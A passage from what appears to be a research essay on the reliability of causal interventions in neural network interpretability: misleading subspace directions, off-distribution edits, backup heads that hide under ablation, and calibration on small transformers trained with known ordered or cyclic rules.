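A flexible search can find a direction that changes the answer even though the model doesn't normally use it. In a toy network described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), swapping along a misleading direction works as well as swapping the unit that normally carries the information. The geometry is simple. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two hidden states and $g$ the direction that raises the log-odds of an answer most steeply. To a first approximation, swapping the whole state changes the log-odds by $g \cdot \Delta$, and swapping only the part along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes them by

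$$(g \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

Suppose the states differ only along the first of two axes, $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the answer depends only on the second, $g = (0, 1)$. Swapping the whole state has no effect, but swapping only along the diagonal $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the log-odds by 0.5, because it turns a difference on the first axis into a change on the second. Swapping along the other diagonal changes them by −0.5, so the two effects cancel when the whole state is swapped. The 2023 paper recommends removing the part of $d$ that later layers can't read and repeating the swap. In this example, that leaves the direction $(0, 1)$, and the effect disappears.

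Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that swapping a direction often changes a model's answer more than swapping the whole state at the same place. They used distributed alignment search to find directions in six small models, and the direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one film review, swapping the whole state at a verb moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the entire input did, while swapping only the direction moved it 86% as far. When the researchers held later attention at its values from the run without the swap, the direction's effect also fell to 9%.

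The excess came largely from the search objective. A direction that Tanyel and Ayvaz trained to match the effect of the whole state did so closely. The difference between group averages, which involves no search, had 0.88 times the effect of the whole state when they added up the results from all but one task. This supports fitting $v$ to items shown alone instead of searching for a direction that changes the verdict.

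The same explanation could account for why, in the study of written numbers, swapping one direction at the first number worked far better than swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend measuring the effect of the whole-state swap both alone and together with another part of the input, and using the larger effect as the standard. For a number like 60, researchers could swap the states at both digits. If the whole-state swap still had little effect, the success of the single direction would not be evidence that Qwen normally reads the number there.

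Searches that aren't restricted to linear directions are even riskier. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently flexible search can match any algorithm to any network. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even in networks with random weights.

Edits can also produce states that never occur normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* illustrates this with an example in which the normal states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc even though each coordinate is normal on its own. Giving the Thames the encoded length of the Nile might similarly produce a combination that no real river has. The edit is harmless if what is unusual about the state doesn't affect later layers, but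 the result is misleading if it triggers a process that the model doesn't otherwise use.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studied the harmful case by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could respond to edited states, so the researchers knew which edits succeeded through them. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of the successful edits found by distributed alignment search worked mainly through these pathways, except with a type of pathway that kept every neuron within its normal range.

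In the pronoun task, edits that succeeded through a hidden pathway tended to produce states closer to normal ones than genuine successes did, so measuring that distance did not expose them. A better check was to hold later neurons within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well unless the pathway itself kept every neuron within its normal range.

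Without added pathways, successes that depended on abnormal neuron activity were rare in GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8%. In Qwen2.5-7B, they made up about 30% of successes in one grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen kept the search from using the genuine direction and edited the final token. The danger is therefore greatest when a researcher keeps searching after the obvious direction has failed.

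The opposite error is to conclude that the model doesn't use a value because removing it had little effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight attention heads in GPT-2 small that are known to act as backups for the primary heads. Removing any one of them alone made it look unimportant. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each alone separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.94 when the ranking used how much more each head mattered after the primary heads were removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* explains this backup behavior differently, proposing that some heads already work against the primary ones in the intact model.

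Under either explanation, removing one direction can leave the answer unchanged even if the model normally uses that direction. This may be why Gemma's choices hardly changed when Gilg and colleagues removed the direction that steered it. A more informative test would remove several directions that predict the value together, hold later components at their original activity so that they can't compensate, and measure margins instead of counting changed answers. A control should remove the same number of directions, chosen to carry as much of the variation in hidden states without predicting the value.

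### Calibration on models with a known rule

Researchers can measure how often the whole procedure gives the wrong result by applying it to small models trained to compare by a known rule. One model should learn an ordered relation that a single value per item can represent, and another should learn a cyclic relation, which single values cannot represent.

One good starting point for the ordered case is *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026). Singh trained one-layer transformers on 10 to 20 made-up items, showing them only comparisons between neighbours in a hidden order. The models learned to compare distant items they had never seen together, and by then the items' representations lay roughly along a line. With 15 items, their positions on the line had a correlation of 0.96 with their ranks, and the log-odds of the right answer grew with the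 distance between two items.

Singh also explains why training might favour this arrangement. Suppose the network reads a score $s_i$ for item $i$ along one fixed direction, neighbours must differ by at least $\gamma$, and training keeps the representations $h_i$ as short as possible. The solution to

$$\min \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \lVert h_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{i+1} - s_i \ge \gamma$$

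puts all $N$ items on a line with equal gaps. The proof assumes that the network compares scores, however, so it can't show that the trained network does, and Singh did not edit the representations. The changed-partner test would fill this gap. It should use the best checkpoint, because accuracy on distant pairs declined with further training, and it should use the measured positions, because the items at the two ends lay further out than equal gaps would imply.

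Two other papers offer similar models. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) analyses small transformers that learned to infer an order, by examining their attention patterns and removing components. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) argues that on such a task attention spreads evenly over the input, which reduces a one-layer transformer to a simple two-layer network. It would be easier to check by hand what an edit should do in a network that simple.

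For the cyclic case, Singh examined only month names in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The order of the months matched a straight line less well (correlation 0.41) than the order of the digits did (0.81). But this model had not been trained to compare months by a cyclic rule. A suitable rule would place 15 items in a circle and let each beat the next seven. Every item would then win seven of its 14 comparisons, so no ranking would fit the results.

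A network might learn this rule by encoding each item's place on the circle. That place is a single number but not an item value, because a higher number isn't better against every partner. Moving an item one place forward should make it beat one partner it used to lose to and tie with a neighbour it used to beat. The procedure is too lenient if it finds item values in this model. If it finds none in the ordered model, either it is too strict or the network solves the task another way.

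That ambiguity remains because researchers know which rule they trained the network to follow, but not how the network carries it out. They can remove it by writing a known algorithm directly into a transformer's weights, as some benchmarks do. One such model could add up the facts about each item before comparing the totals, and another could compare the items fact by fact and then add up the differences. Both would give the same verdicts and pass the changed-partner test, so researchers could use them to check whether tracing the copied information can separate the two methods.

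The procedure could work on small models but fail on large ones, which have more ways to reach an answer. Researchers could use Liu and Chen's method to test it on larger models by adding a hidden pathway that affects comparisons only after an unusual edit, then counting how often the procedure wrongly identifies the pathway as an item value.
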